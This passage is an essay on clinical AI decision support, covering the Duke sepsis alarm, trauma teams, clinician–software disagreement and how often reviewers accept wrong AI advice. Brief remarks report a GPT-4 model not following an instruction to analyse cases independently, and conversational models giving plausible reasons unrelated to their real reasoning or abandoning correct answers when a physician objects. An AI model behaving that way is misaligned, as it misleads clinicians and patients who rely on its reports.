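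Another is miscalibrated uncertainty, which means that a system's stated confidence does not match how often it is right. If a program estimates a 90% chance of disease for each of a hundred patients, about 90 of them should have it. If only 70 do, a doctor who trusts the estimate will be too sure of the diagnosis for every one of those patients.

Both problems are worse when the system does not explain its answers, because the doctor cannot see where an answer went wrong. Grote judges an explanation by whether it helps doctors discover the algorithm's incorrect diagnoses. That standard is hard to meet when doctors are in a hurry and when little is often known about what causes a disease.

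The remaining source is the social and technical setting in which people use the software. They may check the same program's output carefully in a quiet reading room but not at all at four in the morning.

Grote and Berens also point out that clinicians have to adjust to the algorithm before it can assist them. Beginners may find this hardest. Grote reports that novices are especially inclined to adopt an algorithm's diagnosis over their own, and worries that this could make it harder for them to become experts. If so, using the software would gradually leave clinicians less able to question it, as they are supposed to do.

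### The sepsis alarm at Duke

A sepsis alarm at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina shows how much "the setting" can include. Sepsis is an abnormal inflammatory response to infection that can cause organ failure. It is the leading cause of death among hospital inpatients in the United States, and experts often disagree about whether a patient has it. Duke had already tried automatic warnings for patients who were getting worse. Messages popped up more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, staff cancelled 86% of the messages, and patients did no better.

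The replacement, Sepsis Watch, went live in the emergency department on 5 November 2018, according to Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. Duke Health says the model was trained on 50,000 patient records. Every hour, the model calculated a risk score for each adult patient from medical history, vital signs, laboratory results and medicines. A score above 60% turned the patient's entry red on an iPad. A separate check every five minutes turned the entry black if the patient already met the hospital's criteria for sepsis.

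The next steps depended on people. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes how a nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watched the app on an iPad and telephoned the emergency physician about every patient marked red or black. The physician, who did not see the app, decided whether the patient needed treatment for sepsis. If so, the nurse used the app to track the treatment until it was complete. Duke's clinicians believed that most failures came from missed follow-up rather than missed diagnosis, so most of the app's functions tracked patients and their treatment.

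These calls must have been hard to make. Only about one in five patients above the 60% line turned out to have sepsis, so most red entries were false alarms. The model was miscalibrated. Its fact sheet described the output as a probability, and a nurse who read it that way would have expected at least three in five of these patients to have sepsis. The nurse also could not say why the model had flagged someone. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* quotes Dina Sarro, a Duke nurse, who found that physicians were sometimes indifferent or suspicious. When they asked for a reason, she had no good answer, "because it's based on an algorithm".

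So the nurses took on work that nobody had designed. Before calling a physician, they read the patient's full record so that they could present the whole case and answer questions. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call this repair work because it mended the usual relations between nurses and doctors, which the new alarm had upset. Nurses now had to call physicians unasked and tactfully suggest a diagnosis. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that nurses drew on what they knew of the team's schedules. Staff also learned how far to trust the scores. Sendak and colleagues think the staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and corrected this with experience.

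A test of the model alone would have shown none of this. The model's area under the curve was 0.94 on six months of emergency patients from 2018, and it would have been the same if the nurses had made no phone calls.

The figure also doesn't show that the model's inputs included actions doctors take when they already suspect sepsis, such as giving antibiotics or measuring lactate in the blood. Sendak and colleagues sensibly included these because they made the predictions more accurate, but a model with such inputs can score well partly by repeating the doctor's own suspicion. That counts as a success when the model is tested on past records, but a physician phoned about the patient may answer that the antibiotics are already being given.

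The model still needs testing, because tact cannot make random scores useful and patients elsewhere may differ from Duke's. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on emergency department patients from another health system, Summa Health, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025). But even a hospital with excellent test results would need nurses with the time and standing to make the calls. *Invisible clinical labor driving the successful integration of AI in healthcare* (2022) notes that staff time was the largest resource that Sepsis Watch needed. It describes similar work around a program that looks for advanced heart failure. The program flagged a patient after five hospital stays, but a nurse coordinator dismissed the referral because COVID-19 had caused the stays and the patient had recovered.

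That nurse is a good example of an effective team check because she had information the program lacked and dismissing referrals was part of her job. *Redefining intelligence* warns against assuming that this happens wherever people can overrule an algorithm. In policing and criminal justice, where researchers have studied this more, human supervisors often fail to scrutinise the output.

The Duke papers have limits as evidence. Most of their authors helped build or run the tool, although an anthropologist with separate funding did interviews and watched staff at work. The papers show how a hospital got people to use an alarm, but not whether the alarm saved lives, which a registered trial was still examining.

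Sendak and colleagues use "sociotechnical" to describe the whole arrangement of model, app, nurses, physicians, committees and habits, while Hatherley uses it to describe the software as one agent within that arrangement. The difference matters when someone asks whether "the system" is safe. At Duke, the alarm was safe to use partly because a nurse read the chart, so a hospital that buys only the model does not get everything that made the alarm safe.

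### Who is acting in a trauma room

Emergency teams are less orderly than Sepsis Watch, which had a fairly stable chain from score to nurse to physician. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an emergency team at Children's National Hospital in the United States, which treats about 600 injured children a year in its resuscitation rooms. The team may get a few facts from the ambulance, such as the child's age, vital signs and how the injury happened. It then examines the child according to a standard protocol while its leaders decide on urgent measures such as a blood transfusion.

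Mastrianni, Kmetz-Cutrone and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Decision Making*, reviewed videos of 12 resuscitations of children and reanalysed 27 interviews with members of trauma teams. They found that agency can shift within a team during an emergency. This complicates any account in which software shares a decision with "the clinician", because it assumes that there is always one clinician and that it is always the same person. For example, if a warning goes to the team leader's screen just as someone else takes charge of the airway, it may not reach the person who needs it. They conclude that designers should support collaboration and people's ability to act, as well as the decision itself.

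Their method was actor-network theory, an approach from sociology that treats objects as actors alongside people, because objects too can change what happens. *Decision support in the management of musculoskeletal disorders*, which applies the theory to physiotherapy, explains two of its main ideas, delegation and translation. In delegation, people hand work to a technology, and the technology in turn shapes what people do. Duke, for example, gave a model the job of checking patients every hour, and nurses took on a round of phone calls. Translation is the process in which the actors settle their roles and how much freedom each has to act. The theory counts anything that makes a difference as an actor, so calling a monitor an actor gives no reason to think that it has intentions.

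Mastrianni and colleagues also compare decision-support systems with clinical practice guidelines, and suggest that the software, like the guidelines, may affect how clinicians train and their "clinical gaze", the learned way of looking at a patient. The comparison is useful because it links the software to a familiar effect. A protocol that puts breathing checks before circulation checks already directs a team's attention, and doctors trained on it come to see patients in that order. However, the study's material on software concerns systems that staff were imagining, so its remarks about training are predictions.

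### The people behind the software

Some readers will reasonably object to calling software an agent, because doing so can draw attention away from the people whose choices led to its errors. A company that trained a model on the wrong patients, or a hospital that bought the model without testing it, can deflect blame by saying "the AI missed it."

A proper sociotechnical description of a medical system has to include the people who develop and supply it. De Boer and Kudina do this with IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. Oncologists in Taiwan found that its recommendations followed American prescribing habits, although Taiwanese patients often receive lower doses to limit side effects. It is true that Watson was biased, but it is more informative to say that IBM trained the program at a single New York hospital whose patients were mostly affluent, and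 then offered it to hospitals in other countries. Reinmund and colleagues similarly trace the problems of such tools to conditions in both design and use, and not only to the moment when a clinician reads the output.

At Duke, the description also changed what people did. Sendak and colleagues placed accountability more on the people who designed and managed the tool than on individual clinicians. The development team adopted the rule "You build it, you own it" and kept a large monitor in its office showing the model's scores. A committee of nursing, medical and technical leaders met monthly to deal with staff complaints. Before the launch, the clinical team had discussed turning the system off if it did not improve care.

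The people who buy a medical system need as much attention as the people who build it. In *Before Deployment*, Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen (2026) studied early work to introduce Apollo, a commercial program for reading brain scans of stroke patients. They found that making such a program usable involves connecting its outputs to existing routines and to relations of responsibility, and that this work begins before anyone uses it on a patient. Someone has to decide who acts on a result, and that person is easy to overlook in an account that starts with the software.

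I think the reply succeeds only for descriptions that name people and their choices. The phrase "sociotechnical agent" does not do that by itself, and a hospital could use it to blame the computer in more impressive language. Actor-network theory carries a similar risk because it counts both the model and the manager who bought it as actors, though only the manager can answer questions about the purchase.

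Even in Duke's careful description of Sepsis Watch, nurses, physicians and managers helped to shape the system, but patients did not. An ethics board and the ordinary routines of care represented their interests. In Kudina and de Boer's terms, the patient was the member of the triad missing from the alarm's design.

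## Whether the system is a tool, an adviser or a member of the team

A thermometer affects what a clinical team does without belonging to the team. Medical software can affect it far more, and people now often call the clinicians and the software a human-machine team, meaning one or more people and a system that together produce the decision to be judged. The term does not specify the software's role. The software could be a tool that a clinician uses and checks like any other instrument, or an adviser that gives an opinion on the case but has no further part in the work. It could also be a member of the team, in which case colleagues could perhaps question and correct it as they do each other. That would make Hatherley's argument about team checks much stronger.

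### What a team requires of its members

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) set out what people need to act jointly. They start with a "Basic Compact", an agreement, usually unspoken, to work towards shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination. Members may have to set aside their own short-term aims, and anyone who is about to drop out has to tell the others. For example, a nurse who leaves a resuscitation without telling the team breaks the compact.

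People who work together also need to predict each other's actions to plan their own. They need to be able to redirect each other when conditions change. And they need common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share, which takes effort to maintain. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called that person to make sure.

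Two more conditions, mutual dependence and answerability, come up in arguments about medical teams. Members are mutually dependent when each needs the others' work. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, makes this central to designing machines that work with people. A person is answerable if others can ask for their reasons and the person can reconsider in response. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* distinguishes this from accountability, which also involves facing consequences when a decision falls short.

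In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into the kind of compact that people make. They thought some future agents might be teammates, but only in the way that "a young child or a novice" can be. Software has improved enormously since then, so the conditions are worth applying again.

### Three systems and five conditions

| Condition | Sepsis alert | Image reader | Conversational model |
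|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | Developers and the hospital choose it | Developers choose it | Can restate a goal and work on a revised one, but makes no commitment to it |
| Mutual dependence | Clinicians use the warning; the score uses their measurements | Mostly one-way, since the software needs only the scan | Clinicians supply the case and get ideas and criticism back |
| Predictability to one another | Staff can learn when it goes off; it does not anticipate their workload | High for a locked version, but only in one direction | Lower, since answers to the same case can vary |
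| Openness to direction | The hospital can change the settings | The reader can ignore a mark but cannot correct the software | Takes instructions in ordinary language, but does not always follow them |
| Answerability | None | None | Can give reasons and change its answer |

All three fall short most clearly on the shared goal. A nurse with three emergencies on the ward will not interrupt a doctor about a borderline blood pressure, but an alarm with a fixed threshold will. Klein and colleagues warn that such thresholds usually set off alarms too early and too often, or too late. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) add in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* that even when a machine has a lot of freedom in how it reaches a goal, a human chose that goal, and that person's interests may differ from the user's. For example, a hospital that fears penalties for missed sepsis might choose a more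 sensitive setting than its nurses would.

Mutual dependence between doctors and the system is easier to find, but it has a drawback. The Duke sepsis model used doctors' actions as inputs, so it depended on the people it was supposed to alert and was least useful when nobody yet suspected sepsis.

Radiologists can learn to predict how an image reader will behave, whether or not it can predict what they will do. They can learn, for example, that a locked version tends to mistake blood vessels for nodules. But Klein and colleagues also want a teammate to signal when it is in trouble. They describe aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without alerting the crew, until it reaches its limit and the pilots suddenly have to take over a plane that is hard to control. An image reader has a similar fault if it reports the same confidence for its marks on a blurred scan as on a sharp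 one.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, set two basic requirements for automation, that users can see what it is doing and will do next, and that they can direct it. Directing most medical software is slow, because clinicians have to complain and a committee has to meet before the developer changes a setting. A conversational model takes instructions immediately, but it may not follow them. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US physicians written cases and a customised version of the conversational model GPT-4. One group wrote their own answers first, then pasted them in with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. Newer models may follow such an instruction better,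 but giving the model the case without the physician's answers is safer.

Since 2004, software has changed most in its answerability. A physician can now ask a conversational model why it prefers one diagnosis, object to the reason and get a revised answer. This is much closer to talking with a colleague than getting a sepsis alert is. The value of the exchange is still hard to judge, because a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with how it reached its answer, and it may change a correct answer simply because the physician objected.

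### Colleague, instrument or half-remembered lecture

The strongest claim that AI is a team member comes from a brief on diagnosis by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which describes AI as a member of the diagnostic team that can understand, reason, relate and collaborate. The brief acknowledges that definitions of health care teams generally include only humans and treat technology as an "ancillary tool". Its description fits how it feels to use a conversational model, but none of the approved products it gives as examples can relate to people. Those products detect breast cancer on mammograms, skin cancer on clinical images and diabetic eye disease on pictures of the retina.

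Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, discuss teams for a more practical reason. They compare good hospital care to a motor-racing pit crew, whose members each have a defined job. Such teams work better when their members understand the task in similar ways, and researchers have methods for eliciting that understanding. Merry and colleagues treat explaining a model as the same kind of work, which starts with deciding who the explanation is for, what language it should use and what purpose it serves. This is good advice, since a chart of input weights that satisfies a statistician may be useless to a nurse. But it applies equally well to explaining an instrument, so it doesn't depend on treating the system as a member of the team.

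In *The AI Colleague*, Yuh, Cho and Lee (2026) use "colleague" as a deliberate provocation for teaching and "consequential participant" as the more exact term. They want students to question an algorithm as readily as they would a senior doctor's plan. One method is the "two-challenge rule" from AHRQ's team training, under which anyone with a safety concern must raise it at least twice, then escalate it if nobody acknowledges it. Yuh and colleagues ask how this would work for a nurse who notices that a readmission score keeps rating patients from one group as low risk. The algorithm cannot acknowledge her concern and nobody in the room built it, so she has to take the concern to someone outside the ward. In this case, the rule works only because she does not treat the software as a colleague.

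Glenn Cohen's comparison with a doctor's half-remembered lectures goes to the opposite extreme. It suits a program that summarises research but fits the oesophageal tool poorly, because lectures don't give a 90% prediction for the patient under discussion.

Other critics object to the language of teamwork. In a book passage reprinted in *Hitting the Books*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman replies to Klein and colleagues that human teammates are very different from computers. He prefers "tele-bots", devices under human control. According to SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*, he worries that the teammate metaphor encourages designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do better. He adds in his own slides that only humans are legally and morally liable.

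Evans and colleagues object that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, but most people's AI "co-workers" will probably belong to their employer. Sarkar (2023) thinks calling AI a collaborator also takes credit from the people whose labour went into it. In medicine, those people would include the radiologists who outlined tumours on thousands of training scans.

Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, find the debate "quite sterile" and propose the word "sidekick" instead. They would have a point if the word made no difference to how people behave. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. The managers reviewed documents containing planted errors, and the researchers attributed the documents to an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically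 significant difference to the main outcomes.

The exception was the 23% of managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a staff or workflow chart. With the "AI employee" label, these managers caught about 16% fewer errors than with the "AI tool" label and were 22 percentage points more likely to ask for another review. They also assigned less accountability to themselves and more to the software. This shift in accountability appeared only in this group, although MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* presents it as a general result. Their organisations tended to be larger and keener on AI, so the chart may not be why the label mattered there.

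Another 2026 paper, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, proposes that people who work with an AI hold themselves more responsible for a bad outcome than people who work with a human colleague. This is compatible with the finding of Wiles and colleagues, since a manager could feel more responsible when working with software than with a person, and still feel less responsible once the firm calls the software an employee. Neither experiment tested clinicians. Even so, a hospital has little to gain from calling its triage program a team member, and doing so may weaken the checking that the hospital relies on. Matthew Kropp, who worked on the labelling study, told Fortune (2026) that AI "can't be hired or fired", so a person has to be responsible for the process.

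### How clinicians describe what they work with

The most detailed account of a deployed system predates the use of conversational models in hospitals. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 physicians and nurses between October 2018 and April 2019. All of them used TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis alarm, at a 285-bed hospital in the north-eastern United States. TREWS had replaced a rule-based alarm that one physician called "irritating" because it prompted for another lactate test every time the physician opened the patient's chart.

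Henry and colleagues conclude that the clinicians saw themselves as partners of the system, but the clinicians' comments come closer to describing an adviser. They called it a "second pair of eyes", and physicians said they relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with it. An emergency physician pointed out that it could not help with information it did not have, such as how a patient looks in bed.

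Most of them could not say how the new alarm worked, and some wrongly thought it only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, but this did not put them off. They learned what to expect from it by watching it with different patients, and they also relied on colleagues' recommendations and published studies. After staff gave feedback, the developers made the alarm wait for a sign of organ dysfunction, so that a doctor who went to the bedside could find something to confirm. Although the alarm could not answer questions, it was enough for staff in this hospital that they could predict what it would do and had some influence over how it worked.

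This evidence comes from 20 people describing their own thinking, all at one hospital where the system was popular. Physicians said that an alert might make them think of another diagnosis, which they distinguished from "swaying" them, but it is hard for people to tell which has happened to them. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 14 of the 43 physicians who answered before consulting the model entered only the required case and answers, yet all 14 changed something after reading its response.

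Newer surveys find similar attitudes. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 31 of 57 acute-care clinicians called AI "helpful but supplementary". Three-quarters trusted it for stable patients on a ward, but only 44% did for critically ill patients in intensive care.

Calling the software a tool does not guarantee that anyone will check it. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, one family doctor wanted AI "strictly as a tool" and dreaded becoming its servant. Another assumed that the software had already passed the proper approval process, and did not double-check its output because doing so would "do away with the value of it". People treat a good thermometer the same way, and few doctors take a temperature twice, although they often question a colleague's opinion.

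### When the radiologist and the software disagree

A disagreement between a clinician and the software shows the software's place in the team. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) begins with a CT scan that a physician judges normal but on which an AI system detects an abnormality.

Philosophers have long argued about what to do when you disagree with a peer, someone about as competent and well informed on the question as you are. On the equal-weight view, you should take the peer's opinion as seriously as your own and become less confident, while on the steadfast view you may reasonably keep your opinion. Pozzi and colleagues doubt that software can be a peer in this sense, but a clinician still has to decide how much weight to give its output.

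If the error rates were known, we could calculate how to weigh the two readings. Suppose that one in ten patients like this one has the abnormality. The radiologist is right about 80% of abnormal scans and 80% of normal ones, the software is right about 90% of each, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the radiologist reads this patient's scan as normal and the software classifies it as abnormal, the chance that she has the abnormality is 20%. Although the software is more accurate, it is probably wrong about this patient, because most such patients are healthy. But a 20% chance is still far too high to send her home without another look.

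In practice, nobody knows these figures for a particular kind of patient, and the software's stated confidence may be miscalibrated. Two radiologists who disagreed would not need the figures, because they could look at the scan together. One might point out that the supposed nodule continues into the next slice and must be a blood vessel. Each could check the other's reasoning, and people are much better at finding weak points in someone else's reasoning than in their own. A radiologist cannot have this exchange with opaque software, which marks the scan without giving an argument to examine. Pozzi and colleagues cite evidence that explanations added afterwards can give users a false sense of justification.

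Some philosophers conclude that the clinician should defer to the system. Pozzi and colleagues attribute this position to Bjerring and Busch and to Grote and Berens. Bjerring and Busch argue that doctors have a duty to follow a system that outperforms them, although they worry about what this would do to patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens's 2020 paper describes a clinician and an algorithm that reach different skin diagnoses with similar confidence. They say that deferring seems reasonable, especially for a novice, because the algorithm has probably learned from several experts. But they also say that the decision to defer lacks proper support, since nobody can currently judge how reliable the algorithm is in a particular case. They fear that doctors will defer to protect themselves, because a doctor who is wrong has an excuse if they followed the software but looks reckless if they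 overruled it.

Official guidance tends to favour human judgement over the system's output. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can disregard or reverse its output. Pozzi and colleagues object that being allowed to overrule a system doesn't help people decide when to do so. Overruling can also do harm. Their example is a rollercoaster at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where five people were seriously injured in 2015 after a person overrode a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that similar cases in medicine are poorly documented, so nobody knows how common they are.

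The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which another physician must give a second opinion if a diagnostic system's output conflicts with the diagnosis of the physician in charge. Two physicians can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which a physician and a program cannot do. The rule is clear and a hospital could adopt it immediately. But a second opinion takes time that a patient with a blood clot in the lung may not have, and the second physician may disagree with both the first physician and the system.

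A rule that sends a scan to another physician when the radiologist and the software disagree can't catch mistakes on which they agree. Suppose 100 patients have a dangerous nodule, and the radiologist and the software each miss ten of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only about one patient, and the rule will send about nine of the radiologist's ten misses to another physician. If they miss the same ten, the rule will catch none of them. Pozzi and colleagues use the term "false confirmation" for cases in which both are wrong and their agreement makes the clinician more confident. A hospital that adopts the rule should therefore also have someone reread a sample of the scans on which the two agreed.

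Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard protocol for disagreements between clinicians and programs, and want clinicians to find out what each disagreement is about. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding. A hypothetical program recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor, who has heard how much the patient fears another bleed, prefers to monitor the clot without treating it. Both may have read the scan correctly but differ because the doctor has information that the program lacks, and because treatment guards against the clot while monitoring guards against bleeding. The doctor might compromise on a short course of blood thinners.

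This approach works well for treatment, where there are intermediate options and the patient's wishes matter. It works less well for the CT scan, because the abnormality is either there or not. A compromise can also be worse than either option, and Pozzi and colleagues have no evidence that patients do better with a compromise. A doctor without a protocol at four in the morning will probably do whatever is easiest to defend.

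A reasonable default depends on the kind of disagreement. If it is about what a scan shows, the radiologist should look again at the place the software marked and then, if the patient can safely wait, ask a colleague who has not seen either reading. If it is about treatment, the doctor should first check what information the software lacked. In an emergency, the doctor has to consider which mistake would do more harm. For the woman with the cough, doctors should not cancel a biopsy that the radiologist thinks she needs because the software rated her as low-risk, since an unnecessary biopsy would usually harm her less than an untreated cancer.

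### The patient as someone who can ask why

Patients can also take part in this reasoning. AHRQ gives the example of Ms Hopkins, a 72-year-old whose smartwatch warned her three times in a month about an abnormal heart rhythm. She felt fine and did not trust the watch, so she did not call her doctor. At her yearly check-up, her electrocardiogram was normal, but she mentioned that her sister has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and wondered whether she needed more tests. The watch and the electrocardiogram may both be right, because this rhythm can come and go. Her doctor would not have known about the discrepancy if Ms Hopkins had not brought it up.

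*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* generalizes this claim using the idea of "fellow workers" from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which reasoning means offering others reasons that they could question or accept. On this view, patients can contribute more than their preferences, even without medical expertise. When a patient asks why the doctor agrees with the software, the doctor has to put a reason into words, and people who expect to explain themselves tend to think more carefully.

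The article acknowledges that earlier attempts to reduce automation bias by making clinicians more accountable had little success. It suggests that a conversation with a patient may work better, but cites no trial showing this. Many patients are also too ill or too frightened to question anybody. In response to the concern about burdening patients, the article argues that they would be answerable only as partners in a discussion and would not be liable for the outcome.

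In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care*, a 71-year-old man wondered whether doctors would feel pressure to conform to the algorithm. Other patients thought the tool could remind a doctor of something forgotten, such as a patient's kidney problems. Patients can raise such points about their own care only if they know that the software was involved.

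### Taking part without being a member

Current systems meet some of the conditions for team membership. Clinicians can learn to predict how a sepsis alert or an image reader will behave, hospitals can adjust these systems, and a conversational model can take instructions and discuss its answer. But none of them commits itself to the team's goal or bears any consequences if the patient dies. Comparing a locked model to a novice is too generous in one respect, because the model does not learn from a colleague's corrections as a novice should.

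"Tool" suits the image reader, and "adviser" suits the conversational model and, more loosely, the sepsis alert. "Teammate" is the wrong word for all three, but each can still be part of a team process, since that requires only that its output changes what the team does at some step.

Hatherley's argument needs more than this, because colleagues check each other partly by asking for reasons and expecting an honest answer. A team can do this with a person who presents the software's output and is prepared to defend or withdraw it. The Duke nurses took on this role when they read the full chart before phoning a physician.

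## When a clinician's review catches the system's errors

A Duke nurse who read the full chart before phoning a physician could stop some of the sepsis alarm's mistakes, but presumably let others through. How many mistakes get past a reviewer depends on how often the system is wrong and what the reviewer does when it is.

### The chance that an error survives

A wrong output survives review if the system gets a case wrong and the reviewer then accepts what it produced. To find the chance that both happen, we multiply the chance of the first by the chance of the second given the first:

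P(error survives) = P(system wrong) × P(reviewer accepts, given that the system is wrong)

Suppose a system checks 1,000 scans for nodules and gets 100 wrong. A radiologist who judges each scan independently would miss 20 of these mistakes, leaving errors in 2% of all scans. Another radiologist, who looks at the system's answer first, accepts 60 of the wrong answers. That leaves errors in 6% of scans, although the system is the same and both radiologists may be equally skilled.

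The second factor in the formula can differ greatly from the reviewer's general error rate. Suppose the first radiologist, working alone, misreads 20% of all scans. If her errors are independent of the system's, she will misread about 20 of the 100 scans that it got wrong. But if she and the system both fail on blurred scans, she could misread all 100, even without seeing its output. If she is good at blurred scans, she might misread none. With these two error rates, anywhere from 0% to 10% of scans could end up with a surviving error.

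The radiologist's errors and the system's errors can be dependent for two reasons. The system's output may influence the radiologist, which a hospital can prevent by hiding the output until the radiologist has finished. The same cases may also be hard for both, or both may rely on the same information, and hiding the output does not remove this dependence.

A hospital can learn very little about this from its records of agreement. If both radiologists accept every correct output, the independent one agrees with the system on 920 of the 1,000 scans and the other on 960. Both figures look like sensible cooperation, but the second radiologist lets through three times as many errors. Telling them apart requires knowing which outputs were wrong, from biopsies, patients' later outcomes or errors planted on purpose.

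Buying a more accurate system may not help either. Suppose a new version makes errors on 5% of scans instead of 10%, but the independent radiologist comes to trust it so much that she accepts 60% of its errors instead of 20%. Then 30 errors in every 1,000 scans go uncorrected, up from 20.

### How often people accept a wrong answer

AHRQ's brief on diagnosis notes that keeping a human in the loop relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. Several experiments have measured this by giving clinicians advice the researchers knew was wrong.

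The 60% in the example is realistic for some conditions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time, compared with 79.7% when it was right. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, though they would have misrated some of these mammograms anyway. The product did not exist, and the researchers chose its errors, so the figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice and do not predict how many errors clinicians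 would miss in a real clinic.

Other reviewers have done much better. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, taught medical trainees in a Chinese hospital to tell benign from malignant lung nodules. The trainees heard a lecture, worked through ten cases in a workshop and then classified 30 CT scans. One group of 84 had help from real software while classifying the scans. It marked the nodule and gave a probability of cancer, and it was wrong on five of the 30 scans. The trainees accepted about a third of its wrong classifications. Putting this into the formula gives 5/30 × 1/3, so about 5.6% of all their readings were software errors that survived. (They made many more mistakes by overruling the software when it was right.)

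The novice trainees resisted bad advice better than the experienced radiologists, but the two groups worked under different conditions. The researchers had told the trainees that the software was sometimes wrong, and the top 3% of performers won money. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The tasks also differed, since the trainees had only two answers to choose from. Still, the comparison suggests that the acceptance rate depends on the circumstances, including what people have been told and what they stand to gain, and that a hospital cannot rely on a single rate for all radiologists.

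Written advice can mislead people trained to judge it. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

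The physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed recommendations in half their cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the cases where both groups received sound advice, so the difference was probably larger in the cases where the second group's advice was flawed.

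Zwaan and colleagues object to calling this effect automation bias, and the trial's design supports their objection. To show that the physicians accepted advice against the evidence in front of them, we would need to know what they would have concluded on their own, but the trial offered advice to all of them. If they would have scored 73% unaided, the flawed advice did no damage, and the whole difference comes from the help that the other group received. A physician might also follow wrong advice about a rare disease because she knows too little about the disease to recognize the error, rather than because of automation bias.

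An error that reaches the patient does the same harm whichever name it is given, and the formula includes it in both cases. The distinction matters when a hospital chooses a remedy. A physician who skipped over a contradictory blood test should look at the results again before signing. A physician who had never heard of the disease needs help from a colleague who has, because looking again would not reveal the error.

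There is less evidence from ordinary practice, but it is a little more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which researchers compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. The researchers could hardly tell the two sets apart, and took this as strong evidence that the physicians had not simply copied the chatbot's assessments. That conclusion seems right, but the comparison would not detect a physician who adopted an assessment similar to what physicians usually write, and it does not show what the physicians would have done with a bad assessment.

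### Neither accepting nor rejecting

A radiologist either calls a nodule suspicious or does not. Treatment decisions allow more options, because a doctor can alter a poor recommendation.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied this using a model that recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. They first tested the model on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations scored better overall than the treatment the patients' doctors had given, but the advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, where doctors would most want help.

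The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complex cases each, including one without advice. Five sepsis experts had already rated all the possible treatments. Some physicians saw one recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw options to avoid.

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have done so in only 31.8%. Many chose a treatment one step away from the recommended one, such as the next higher dose of fluid. They did this more often when the advice was poor than when it was good, and when it was poor, these nearby choices were far more often optimal than choices further away. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them reconsider the case, and one felt that someone was "watching over me judging my decision".

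For treatment, then, an error survives the clinician's review if the final treatment is still a bad one. How closely that treatment resembles the system's advice is not enough to show whether the review caught an error.

The study supports giving doctors such advice less strongly than the contrast between 56.3% and 31.8% suggests. Physicians chose optimally in 47.1% of the decisions they made without advice, which was not statistically significantly different from 56.3%. Some also relied on the model uncritically. Physicians who saw a recommendation picked that exact treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for those who had not seen it, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones.

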